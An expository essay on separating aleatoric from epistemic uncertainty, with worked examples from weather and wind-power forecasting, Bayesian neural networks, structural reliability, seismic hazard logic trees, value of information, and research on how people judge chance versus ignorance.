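A forecaster can keep updating the correction as new errors arrive, and the wind-farm method does this every hour. But the update always comes late, and the delay grows with lead time. Someone forecasting El Niño two years ahead learns from forecasts made at least two years ago, and nobody has 40-year-old forecasts from today's climate models to check. The main advantage of disagreement between models here is that it is available before the outcome is known.

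A change in the quantity being forecast causes the same trouble, even in a stable climate. Suppose that the aleatoric variance of 4 is independent from day to day, while the epistemic variance of 5 comes from an error that lasts all month. The error variance of a 30-day average is then

4/30 + 5 ≈ 5.1

A forecaster who knows only that daily errors have a variance of 9, and treats them as independent, calculates a variance of 9/30 = 0.3 for the error in a 30-day average. The resulting 95% interval covers only about 36% of outcomes, because part of the error persists from day to day. The forecaster could correct the interval using past errors in monthly averages, but with only a few months of records, they need to estimate how much of the error persists.

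Estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately doesn't guarantee calibration in new conditions. In the El Niño study, disagreement rose when the forecasts got worse, but not proportionally. A forecaster can take such a rise as a reason to distrust intervals based on past errors, but still has to judge how much to widen them.

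## Can the measured split be trusted?

Forecasters can check a forecast's total uncertainty against outcomes, but they can't check how that total is split between chance and ignorance. If a forecast misses by 3 °C, the outcome doesn't show how much of the miss came from each. The formulas still give a number for each part, and the two numbers add up to the total even if the split is wrong.

### The entropy version

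Much of the criticism concerns the entropy version of the split, which machine-learning researchers use when forecasting categories such as rain or no rain. If the possible outcomes have probabilities pₖ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) gives the entropy and variance versions side by side for neural networks. With θ for the model's parameters, the entropy version is

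H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

The total entropy, H(y), is the entropy of the averaged forecast. As in the earlier coin example, the average entropy given θ (the conditional entropy) counts as aleatoric and the mutual information, I(y; θ), as epistemic. Suppose two equally credible models give a 10% and a 90% chance of rain. The averaged forecast is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so 0.47 bits are aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 are epistemic. If both models gave 50%, the whole bit would be aleatoric.

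Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that these measures give the wrong answers in simple cases. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might consider every bias equally likely. Their epistemic uncertainty should be at its highest, but the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 of epistemic. Mutual information, the epistemic measure, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when someone is sure the coin always lands the same way but doesn't know which, even though that person knows much more about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

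They also object that the epistemic part depends on where the beliefs are centred. A bias known to lie between 0.3 and 0.7 is known as precisely as one between 0.45 and 0.85, but they report 0.04 bits of epistemic uncertainty for the first and 0.08 for the second. The 0.08 appears to be a mistake, because direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043. The epistemic part still rises as the range moves towards 0 or 1, reaching 0.068 bits for a bias between 0.6 and 1.

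Their most general objection is that the aleatoric part is an estimate made from the forecaster's current beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about the coin can infer only that the true entropy of a toss is between 0 and 1 bit. The 0.72 is an average over those possibilities, so the true value could be higher or lower. They argue that ideal measures would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum before any data arrive. If the aleatoric and epistemic parts had to add up to the total on the same scale, the aleatoric part would then be zero, even for a coin that really is random.

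The variance version does the same, labelling two thirds of the ignorant person's uncertainty about one toss as aleatoric. This is reasonable for a single toss, because learning the coin's exact bias would, on average, leave most of the uncertainty about the next toss in place. But the same knowledge would remove 98% of the variance in the number of heads in the next 100 tosses. Mutual information measures how much learning the parameters would help with one particular forecast, so it is misleading as a measure of how little the forecaster knows.

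### Conflicting definitions

Researchers also disagree about what the measures should capture. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an essay from a machine-learning conference, collects contradictory definitions. One defines epistemic uncertainty as how much the remaining models' forecasts differ, and another as how many models still fit the data. For the coin that always lands the same way, epistemic uncertainty is as large as possible under the first definition, because the two remaining models give opposite forecasts, but close to zero under the second, because only two of infinitely many models remain.

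Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Some researchers define it as the error the best model of a given type would still make with unlimited data. Others define it as the variation in outcomes when the inputs are identical. For the straight line fitted to a noiseless curve, the first definition gives a standard deviation of 0.075 and the second gives zero.

The essay recommends keeping "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough labels and saying exactly which quantity is meant. This would prevent some of the arguments, but it wouldn't show whether a system estimates that quantity well.

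### Beliefs, data and parameters

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the confusion to attempts to fit many quantities into two categories. They say the standard view confuses the uncertainty in a model's predictions with the randomness of the process that generates the data. In their example, a forecaster watches tosses of a fair coin to predict its bias. Each toss adds one bit of entropy to the data, so 1,000 tosses contain 1,000 bits, but the forecaster's uncertainty about the bias can shrink to nothing. The noise in the data is therefore a poor description of the uncertainty that will remain in this forecast.

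They also object to treating randomness in a model's parameters as reducible uncertainty. Suppose a forecast depends only on the sum of two parameters. Enough data will determine the sum and make the forecast precise, but will never determine either parameter separately. Uncertainty about the parameters then remains high even though more data would not improve the forecast.

They propose to define the parts by what would happen if the forecaster kept collecting data. If H_n is the entropy of the forecast after n observations and H_∞ is its entropy after unlimited observations, then

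reducible = H_n − H_∞

and H_∞ is the irreducible part. The standard conditional entropy and mutual information are only estimates of these quantities. They can be far off, as the coin that gave 7 heads in 10 tosses shows. The standard split of its 0.918 bits put 0.057 in the epistemic part, but the actual split depends on the coin's true bias, which the forecaster doesn't know:

| True probability of heads | Irreducible (bits) | Reducible (bits) |
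|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | −0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.449 |

The standard estimate of the reducible part, 0.057, is right on average over everything the forecaster considers possible, but it can be far off for this coin. If the coin is fair, more tosses will make the forecast more uncertain, so the reducible part is negative. If its bias is 0.9, the reducible part is about eight times the estimate.

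The longer 2025 version of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* starts from the decision the forecast is for. The forecaster chooses a penalty for errors, and uncertainty is the smallest penalty they can expect. This is the variance if the penalty is squared error and the entropy if it is logarithmic. The reducible part is how much they expect that penalty to fall with more data, so it also depends on which data they collect and how they learn from it.

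The dependence on data matters most when the model is wrong. The straight line's misfit settles at a standard deviation of 0.075 if the forecaster keeps collecting points between 0 and 1, and at 0.30 if they collect points evenly between 0 and 2. Both figures are "irreducible" for someone committed to a straight line, so a figure for irreducible uncertainty means little without a description of the data that would be collected.

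These definitions are clearer than the standard ones, but no forecaster can observe H_∞. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this and suggest estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would help.

### The order of conditioning

A further problem arises when researchers divide the variance between two sources that affect each other. Let a be an error in the starting state and w an error in the model's parameters, and suppose the forecast quantity is

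y = a + w + aw

where a and w are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The last term is an interaction, because the effect of the model error depends on the starting state. The total variance is 3.

Suppose we condition on a first. For a fixed a, y has mean a and variance (1 + a)². The variance of the means is 1, so we attribute 1 to a. The average of (1 + a)² is 2, so we attribute 2 to w. If we condition on w first, we attribute 1 to w and 2 to a. The interaction has a variance of 1, which is always counted under the source we didn't condition on first.

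| Conditioned on first | Variance given to the starting state, a | Variance given to the model, w |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 2 |
| Model | 2 | 1 |

Both splits follow correctly from the law of total variance, but the starting state accounts for a third of the uncertainty in one and two thirds in the other.

The two AI weather systems that report such a split condition in opposite orders. Hu and colleagues condition on the model's parameters first in Pangu-Bayes, so they count the interaction as uncertainty about the atmosphere. Almeida and colleagues condition on the encoder's noise first in the Aardvark ensemble, so they count it as uncertainty about the model. We therefore can't compare the two systems' percentages directly, even if both estimates are perfect. Hu and colleagues say their split is exact for their model but "not a unique causal partition" of the uncertainty in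 the real atmosphere.

Reporting the interaction as a third part, as one of the Lorenz 96 studies did, would solve this problem. Almeida and colleagues suggest measuring it by keeping the same parts of the network switched off while varying the encoder noise. Until they measure it, nobody knows whether the interaction in their system is large enough to matter.

### Estimates compared with known noise

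Even with agreed definitions and a fixed order, an estimate can be wrong. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) tests this first on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true noise. They generated outcomes from

y = x sin x + xz + ε

where z and ε are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.3. The networks received x but not z, so the true aleatoric variance was 0.09x² + 0.09, which averaged 3.09 over the test cases.

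The study compares three methods. Bayes by Backprop uses Bayesian weights, as Pangu-Bayes does. DropConnect, which is closely related to dropout, switches off random connections in a network. The third method is an ensemble of five independently trained networks. The results below are averages over five artificial datasets.

| Method | Training points | Aleatoric estimate (truth: 3.09) | Epistemic estimate | Squared error of the mean forecast |
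|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 100 | 11.10 | 0.44 | 8.88 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1,000 | 3.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DropConnect | 100 | 3.50 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| DropConnect | 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Ensemble | 100 | 3.33 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble | 1,000 | 3.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The squared error in the last column measures how far the average forecast was from the true mean, so it contains no noise. With 100 training points, Bayes by Backprop had by far the largest error and the smallest epistemic estimate. It underestimated the height of a peak in the curve. Its sampled networks mostly shared this error, so their forecasts differed little and they treated points near the true peak as noise. A user would have wrongly concluded that the outcomes were very random and the model was well known.

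With 1,000 points, all three aleatoric estimates were within about 20% of the truth. The epistemic estimates still differed widely, with DropConnect's nearly four times the ensemble's. The three methods' forecasts had CRPS values within 1% of each other, so a user couldn't have used those scores to tell which epistemic estimate to believe.

### Records from a real turbine

The researchers then used a year of ten-minute records from an operating wind turbine. They increased the number of training records from about 4,000 to 40,000 and kept the inputs the same. The ensemble's epistemic estimate fell by 37%, as it should. But its aleatoric estimate more than doubled, although the turbine's behaviour hadn't changed.

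The likely cause is overfitting. With few records, each network partly memorised them, so its errors on those records were small, and it learned its variance from those errors. To check this, the researchers compared small and large training sets after equal amounts of training. The larger set still gave the higher aleatoric estimate, and longer training on the small set lowered that set's estimate. Neither estimate looks reliable, because the total predicted variance was 65% of the average squared error with the small set and 165% with the full one.

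Epistemic estimates can also fall without any new data. Training Bayes by Backprop for up to four times as long on the same 4,000 records reduced its epistemic estimate to about a fiftieth of its previous value. The coverage of its 90% intervals fell from 95.2% of outcomes to 85.5%. The longer training made the sampled networks agree more closely without adding any information about the turbine.

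The labels worked better when the researchers added an input. Giving the networks current and recent wind speeds in addition to past power output cut the aleatoric estimates by 48–63%, and forecast errors fell too. The wind speeds played the same role as the humidity sensor in the fog example. However, the networks received the wind speed from the same moment as the power they were estimating. Someone forecasting ten minutes ahead wouldn't have that measurement and should expect a smaller gain.

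### Two numbers or one?

If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things, one should sometimes change without the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) checked this for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They tested 19 methods of estimating uncertainty, 12 of which produce both estimates. They compared how the two estimates ranked the images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the images in the same order.

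The correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods and as high as 0.99 for some. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

Combining two separate methods gave a much more independent pair of estimates, with a correlation of only 0.15. One method measures how far an image is from the training images, and the other uses an ordinary network's confidence. But the distance method had been trained to detect the same kind and severity of image corruption that the test used, and it lost its advantage when the corruption became more severe.

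The two estimates can be highly correlated even if both are labelled correctly, because an easy image has little uncertainty of either kind and a hard one may have plenty of both. But if they rank nearly all cases in the same order, a user who has one learns little from the other. Weather forecasts may not give the same figures. In the El Niño study, the aleatoric estimate and the disagreement between networks moved in opposite directions at long lead times.

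### Tests of a split

A forecaster can test a particular system by changing something that should affect mainly one part.

| Test | Result if the labels are right | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Add training data of the same kind | The epistemic part shrinks and the aleatoric part settles at a steady value | The epistemic part doesn't shrink, or the aleatoric part keeps changing |
| Degrade an input and retrain | The aleatoric part rises in line with the errors | The epistemic part takes most of the rise, or neither part moves |
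| Move outside the training range | The epistemic part rises as much as the error of the mean forecast | The epistemic part rises too little, or the aleatoric part takes the rise |
| Use a simulator with known randomness | The aleatoric part matches the known variance, and the epistemic part matches the squared error of the mean forecast on average | One part absorbs the other's error |

The first test needs a fixed amount of training, because extra training alone can make the networks' predictions agree. Wimmer and colleagues ran a version of this test on images, using between 1% and 100% of the training data. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as they added data, whereas the turbine ensemble's estimate rose. A forecaster with little data therefore can't assume that the aleatoric estimate is too high or too low. The design of some systems also makes them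 poorly suited to this test. For example, Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed dropout rate can't respond to the amount of training data.

When Wimmer and colleagues reduced images to 3 × 3 pixels, the aleatoric estimates mostly rose and the epistemic estimates stayed low. This roughly matches the result in the table, but the researchers had expected the epistemic estimates to rise somewhat too, because the task had become harder to learn.

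Retraining matters in this test because a network that has always had a certain input may never have been trained on cases without it. Removing the input then takes away information and also creates an unfamiliar situation, so both the aleatoric and epistemic parts could reasonably rise. Almeida and colleagues didn't retrain their encoder when they withheld the infrared satellite data. The rise in its variance fits their interpretation, but part of that rise may come from the encoder's unfamiliarity with missing data.

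The wind-power study also tested its networks on values of x between 10 and 15, after training them only on values between 0 and 10. All three methods showed more disagreement in the new range, as they should. But where the true curve rose to its next peak, their errors were larger than the disagreement suggested, and their 90% intervals covered only 30–35% of outcomes.

Wimmer and colleagues found that the result of such a test can depend on how uncertainty is estimated. They trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. The polygons raised almost only the epistemic estimate from a method that approximates the posterior around a single trained network, but they raised both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates from an ensemble.

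Testing with a simulator is the most informative because it checks the size of each part as well as the direction of change, but the result may not hold for real data. A compromise is to add random noise of known variance to real outcomes and retrain the model. If the added variance is 1, the aleatoric estimate should rise by about 1 and the epistemic estimate should hardly change.

Almeida and colleagues propose another check for systems like theirs, swapping the two techniques that generate randomness so that the encoder uses dropout and the processor uses learned noise. If the shares of variance moved with the techniques, they would depend more on how each technique generates spread than on where the uncertainty comes from.

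### Choosing what to measure next

A forecaster deciding where to collect data can often use a split that would fail some of these tests, because the forecaster only needs to rank the options. Suppose one coin has given 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, another has given 7 heads in 10, and there is time for one more toss. The first coin has the higher total entropy (1 bit compared with 0.918), but its mutual information is only 0.0007 bits, compared with 0.057 for the second. The second figure could be wrong by a factor of eight, as the table of true biases showed, and the second coin would still be the better one to toss.

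Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in active learning, where a system chooses which examples to learn from next. In their experiments, total entropy was usually a better estimate than mutual information of how far a model's uncertainty would eventually fall. But models trained on data chosen by mutual information made more accurate predictions than those trained on data chosen by total entropy. They suggest that mutual information tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters, which matters more than the eventual fall in uncertainty when data are chosen a little at a time.

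A ranking can fail too. When Bayes by Backprop missed the peak in the artificial data, its networks mostly agreed on the wrong curve, so a forecaster who collected data only where they disagreed might have left the error uncorrected. Taking some measurements at random would protect against this. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that data collection works better when it targets uncertainty about the predictions that matter rather than about the parameters. For a weather service, this would mean ranking possible stations by how much each would improve the forecasts people use.

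## When does the split change a decision?

Someone who has to place a single bet now doesn't need to know how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if it rains tomorrow. If the chance of rain is 50%, the ticket is worth £50 on average. If the buyer instead gives equal weight to two models, one giving a 10% chance of rain and the other 90%, the ticket is worth £10 under the first and £90 under the second, so its average value is still £50. The same holds for a cautious buyer who maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome, because the total probability of rain is the same in both cases.

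*The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the difference between variability and lack of information. This blurring is harmless for a single bet. In *Structural and System Reliability*, Der Kiureghian deliberately combines both kinds of uncertainty into one "predictive estimate" because engineers will use the result to make decisions.

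The total still has to include both kinds of uncertainty. In an example from Li and colleagues, a structure's strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The structure fails if the load exceeds the strength, which has a probability of 0.27%. If the engineer knows only that the mean strength is either 45 or 55, with equal probability, the chance of failure is 1.0% in the first case and 0.06% in the second, an average of 0.54%. Not knowing the mean strength doubles the risk, because a mean of 45 raises the chance of failure by more than a mean of 55 lowers it.

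The 0.54% is a degree of belief, not a forecast of how often such structures fail. If a firm built thousands of them, either about 1.0% or about 0.06% would fail. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers use failure probabilities both as degrees of belief and as frequencies.

### Paying for information

The split matters when the forecaster can learn something before acting. Suppose a gambler wins £100 for correctly calling a coin toss and nothing for a wrong call. One coin is fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, which the gambler thinks equally likely. The forecast for each coin is a 50% chance of heads, so a bet on either coin is worth £50. Before calling, the gambler can pay to inspect one coin.

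Inspecting the fair coin reveals a head on one side and a tail on the other, which the gambler already knew. Inspecting the trick coin reveals how it will land, and raises the value of that bet to £100. The gambler should pay up to £50 to inspect the trick coin and nothing to inspect the fair one. In general,

value of information = (average payoff if the forecaster learns first, then chooses) − (average payoff of the best choice now)

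Most real information falls between these extremes. Suppose a third coin lands one way 70% of the time, but the gambler doesn't know which way. If a trial toss comes up heads, there is a 70% chance that the coin favours heads, so the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

| Coin | Information for sale | Bet's value without it | Bet's value with it | Most the gambler should pay |
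|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Inspection | £50 | £50 | £0 |
| Lands one way 70% of the time | One trial toss | £50 | £58 | £8 |
| Lands one way 70% of the time | Which way it favours | £50 | £70 | £20 |
| Two heads or two tails | Inspection | £50 | £100 | £50 |

Information is worth buying only if there is epistemic uncertainty for it to reduce and it could change a decision. Suppose ice on untreated roads would cost a council £100,000, and tonight's chance of ice is 50%. A new road sensor would change the forecast to either 30% or 70%, with equal probability. If gritting costs £10,000, the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%, so it will grit whatever the sensor shows, and the reading is worth nothing. If gritting costs £50,000, the council should grit at 70% but not at 30%. The sensor then reduces its average cost from £50,000 to £40,000, so the reading is worth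 £10,000.

Der Kiureghian gives the example of an engineer who doesn't know how deep the bedrock is under a planned building. A borehole would show the depth, but without the time or money to drill one, the engineer has to estimate it from boreholes at nearby sites. Drilling is worthwhile if knowing the depth is likely to improve the foundations by more than the borehole costs. A weather service that uses denial experiments to choose sensors faces the same kind of choice. It should care more about which decisions users would change than about how much the forecast error falls.

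### Parts that share an unknown

The total probability of each event is also not enough when several events depend on the same unknown, as the 100 coin tosses showed. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that epistemic uncertainty can make random failures dependent on each other, and that engineers may miss this dependence if they misjudge which kind of uncertainty they have.

Suppose a pipeline has 100 joints, each with a seal from the same batch. There is a 90% chance that the batch is sound, in which case each seal has a 0.1% chance of failing. Otherwise the batch is faulty, and each seal has a 9.1% chance of failing. Any one seal therefore has a 1% chance of failing. The seals fail independently given the batch's quality, but nobody knows the quality. One failure raises the chance that the batch is faulty from 10% to 91%, and the chance that the next seal fails from 1% to 8.3%.

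The pipeline leaks if any joint fails. An engineer who treated the 1% as pure chance would calculate

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A sound batch leaks somewhere with probability 9.5%, and a faulty one almost certainly leaks, so the correct figure is

0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 19%

Failures cluster when components share an unknown condition, such as coming from a faulty batch. A faulty batch may cause nine failures in one pipeline, but the pipeline would have leaked after the first. The TU Delft textbook *System Reliability* gives the general rule that positive dependence lowers the failure probability of a system that fails when any component fails. The rule holds only if each component's total failure probability stays the same. An engineer who left out faulty batches would underestimate that probability and calculate a 9.5% chance of a leak, half the true risk.

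Backups suffer from dependence. Suppose the engineer fits two seals at each joint, so that a joint leaks only if both fail.

| Design | Chance of a leak if all seals fail independently | Chance of a leak with uncertain batches |
|---|---|---|
| One seal per joint | 63% | 19% |
| Two seals per joint, same batch | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Two seals per joint, from unrelated batches | 1.0% | 0.7% |

An engineer who assumed independence would see no reason to pay extra for a second supplier. Keeping the epistemic part separate shows that the second supplier cuts the risk to about an eighth.

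Nuclear engineers call this effect state-of-knowledge correlation, and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives guidance on handling it. If two backup components have the same unknown failure probability p, the chance that both fail is

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

For two seals from the same batch this is 0.00010 + 0.00073, about eight times the value for independent seals. Random events can also make components dependent, since one earthquake shakes every valve in a power station. A report for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concentrates on the equipment for which how such dependence is treated makes an important difference to the calculated risk.

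Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen apply the argument to time as well as to components. Suppose a bridge's yearly chance of collapse is either 0.1% or 9.1%, with the same 90% and 10% weights as the seals. The forecast for its first year is 1%. If the bridge stands for 50 years, its yearly chance is very unlikely to be 9.1%, and the forecast for the next year falls to 0.11%. If the 1% had been purely aleatoric, the forecast would still be 1% after those 50 years.

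### Earthquake forecasts and the mean

Seismologists who assess the risk to a building estimate how often the ground there will shake harder than a given level. They organise the calculation with a logic tree. Each fork is an unresolved question, such as how active a fault is, and each branch is a possible answer, weighted by how credible experts find it.

For example, a tree might have two forks, each with two epistemic alternatives. A fault may produce a large earthquake once a century (weight 0.7) or once every 25 years (0.3). One equation predicts that such an earthquake will typically shake the site at 0.1 g (weight 0.6), and another predicts 0.2 g (0.4), where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

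Even earthquakes of the same size at the same distance shake a site by different amounts. Analysts treat this variation as aleatory and average over it within every branch. Suppose that the logarithm of the shaking is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6. Under the first equation, the chance that an earthquake shakes the site harder than 0.3 g is

1 − Φ(ln(0.3/0.1) / 0.6) ≈ 3.4%

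and under the second it is 25%. Multiplying by the rate of earthquakes gives one answer for each path through the tree. A full analysis also adds up the contributions of many magnitudes and distances, and repeats the calculation for many levels of shaking.

| Large earthquakes | Typical shaking | Weight | Shaking above 0.3 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a century | 0.1 g | 0.42 | Once in 3,000 years |
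| Every 25 years | 0.1 g | 0.18 | Once in 740 years |
| Once a century | 0.2 g | 0.28 | Once in 400 years |
| Every 25 years | 0.2 g | 0.12 | Once in 100 years |

The weighted mean of the four yearly rates is 0.23%, or once in about 440 years. This is the right number for an owner who has to choose a design for one building today. The mean would be the same if the analyst had treated the choice between the equations as chance and averaged over it inside each branch, so a reader can't tell from the mean how the analyst classified the uncertainties.

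Someone who sees only the mean can't tell this site from one where every expert agrees on once in 440 years. They also can't see that more than half of the mean comes from the last branch, which has a weight of only 0.12. If new evidence ruled that branch out, the published hazard would fall by nearly half. An insurer with policies on many buildings near the fault also needs the branches, because whichever branch is correct applies to every building.

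The mean also doesn't show which research would help. On average, learning which equation is right would remove 45% of the variance between the branches, and learning how active the fault is would remove 31%. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* uses this kind of calculation to find what new information would most reduce the uncertainty in a failure probability. It divides the variance of the reliability index, a transformed version of that probability, because the index tends to have a more symmetric distribution.

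Publishing the branches, or at least a median and a range, would preserve most of this information. The range would still be only as good as the tree, because experts choose the weights by judgement and the tree leaves out any model that nobody thought of.

### How people tell chance from ignorance

People seem to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty even if they have never heard the terms. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) begins with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan in 2011. Obama was uncertain about a fact, whether Osama bin Laden was there, and put the odds at 55 to 45. He also worried that even if bin Laden was there, the raid might go wrong by bad luck, as earlier presidents' operations had.

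In Fox and Ülkümen's account, people think about epistemic uncertainty in terms of a single case that is either true or false, and attribute it to their own lack of knowledge. They think about aleatory uncertainty in terms of a range of outcomes that could differ if events were repeated, and attribute it to chance. English speakers tend to say "I'm 90% sure" when the uncertainty is epistemic and "there's a 90% chance" when it is aleatory.

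Children aged four to six make a similar distinction. In an experiment by Robinson and colleagues, they put out trays to catch a block that would come through an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. Most put a tray under each door when the experimenter had not yet drawn the block, but most put a tray under only one when the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden.

The distinction also affects how adults bet, even where expected utility gives them no reason to care. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. They would also rather guess a die roll before it happens than afterwards. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found that the preference for the known urn shrank or vanished when separate groups each priced a bet on only one urn. People may therefore be reacting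 less to their ignorance than to the comparison between the urns, which draws attention to it.

Mistaking chance for ignorance can lead to worse decisions. Suppose one button pays out on 70% of presses and another on 30%, at random. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time. Many people instead press each button about as often as it pays out, which wins only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Fox and Ülkümen cite evidence that these people are looking for a pattern. They are also more likely to find a pattern when there is one, so the habit is a mistake only if the sequence is random.

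### Why knowable events attract extreme probabilities

Someone who is confident that France is slightly larger than Spain should be nearly certain that France is larger, but someone equally confident that one football team is slightly better than another might give the better team only a 60% chance of winning. Fox and Ülkümen therefore predicted that people would give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% when they saw an event as knowable.

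Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) tested this in several ways in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*. They first asked 75 basketball fans about three upcoming games. Some fans read only about the game in question, while others read that the same teams would meet on three dates and gave a probability for one of those games. Thinking of the game as one of several made the fans more cautious. On average, they gave the Chicago Bulls a 63% chance of beating the Detroit Pistons, compared with 72% among fans who read only about the single game.

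In the next study, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 tournament games, then rated how knowable or random some of the results were on a seven-point scale. Probabilities were 3.7 percentage points further from 50% for each extra point towards "knowable". In the quarter of responses rated most knowable, 16% of the probabilities were exactly 0% or 100%, compared with almost none in the quarter rated least knowable. This study alone can't show which caused which, since fans may call a result knowable because they already feel sure of it.

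Another study asked 205 people about 12 subjects, from the sizes of oceans to football matches. The average rating of a subject as knowable had a correlation of 0.91 with how extreme the probabilities were. Some questions might simply have had more lopsided answers, so Tannenbaum and colleagues also asked people to rate the strength of each side, such as two teams or the sizes of two oceans. They then fitted

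p / (1 − p) = (strength of A / strength of B)^k

where p is the probability given to A, and k measures how strongly people respond to the evidence. If A seems twice as strong as B, k = 1 gives A a 67% chance and k = 2 gives it 80%. The fitted k was about four times as large for the subject that people rated most knowable as for the one they rated least knowable.

In a comparison of similar questions, 199 people judged which of two US cities had been warmer, either on average over the previous year or on an arbitrary day. k was 2.17 for the yearly average and 1.53 for the single day. The lower value for the single day makes sense, because a city that is warmer on average can easily be colder on a particular day.

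The last study tried to change people's outlook while keeping the forecasting question the same. A hundred students first predicted a series of Xs and Os. Half read that the series followed a pattern and half that it was random, though both groups saw the same mixture of patterned and random sequences. All of them then forecast which of two cities would be warmer on the following 1 July. Those who had looked for a pattern gave probabilities 2.9 percentage points more extreme. This is the most direct test of cause and effect, but the evidence is fairly weak because the difference was only 1.8 standard errors and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how knowable they rated the temperatures.

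### The effect on accuracy

Seeing events as knowable didn't reliably change how often people picked the right side or their overall Brier scores, but it did change two components of the score. Calibration got worse because people were generally overconfident already and their probabilities became more extreme. Resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, improved. From the lowest to the highest quarter of ratings in the tournament study, calibration error rose from 0.002 to 0.008, and resolution rose from 0.039 to 0.070.

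Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that the improvement in resolution and the worsening in calibration roughly cancelled. Their own estimates fit this only loosely. In two of the three studies they could score, resolution improved at least twice as much as calibration worsened. That should have improved the Brier score, but the score didn't improve measurably. The scores were noisy, so there may have been a modest effect in either direction.

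Separating the questions by difficulty gave a clearer result. People who saw the answer as more knowable scored worse on hard questions, where people tend to be overconfident, and better on easy questions, where people tend to be too cautious.

### Writing down a probability

A forecaster should be most suspicious of a probability near 0% or 100% when the question is hard and the answer is already settled, because the forecaster may still not know it. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest drawing attention to chance in subjects where forecasters are usually overconfident, and to what can be known in subjects where they are usually too cautious. They didn't test this as a way of training forecasters.

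One way to apply the advice is to ask how often similar judgements have turned out right. This is a useful check, but it may overcorrect for overconfidence. Fox and Ülkümen cite several studies in which people were overconfident about individual answers to general-knowledge questions, then underestimated how many they had got right.

The forecaster should also record what could change the number. Suppose two analysts each give a 60% chance that a new product will sell well. One expects next week's customer survey to change this to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. The other has already seen the survey and expects to learn nothing more before the launch. The two forecasts are equivalent if the company has to decide today, but only the first gives it a reason to wait a week.

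Writing down the possible later forecasts also provides a check, because they have to average to the current one, as 90% and 30% do. A forecaster who expects the survey to raise the forecast on average should raise it now. If forecasts for ten products rely on the same survey method, the forecaster should note that, since all ten share its flaws.
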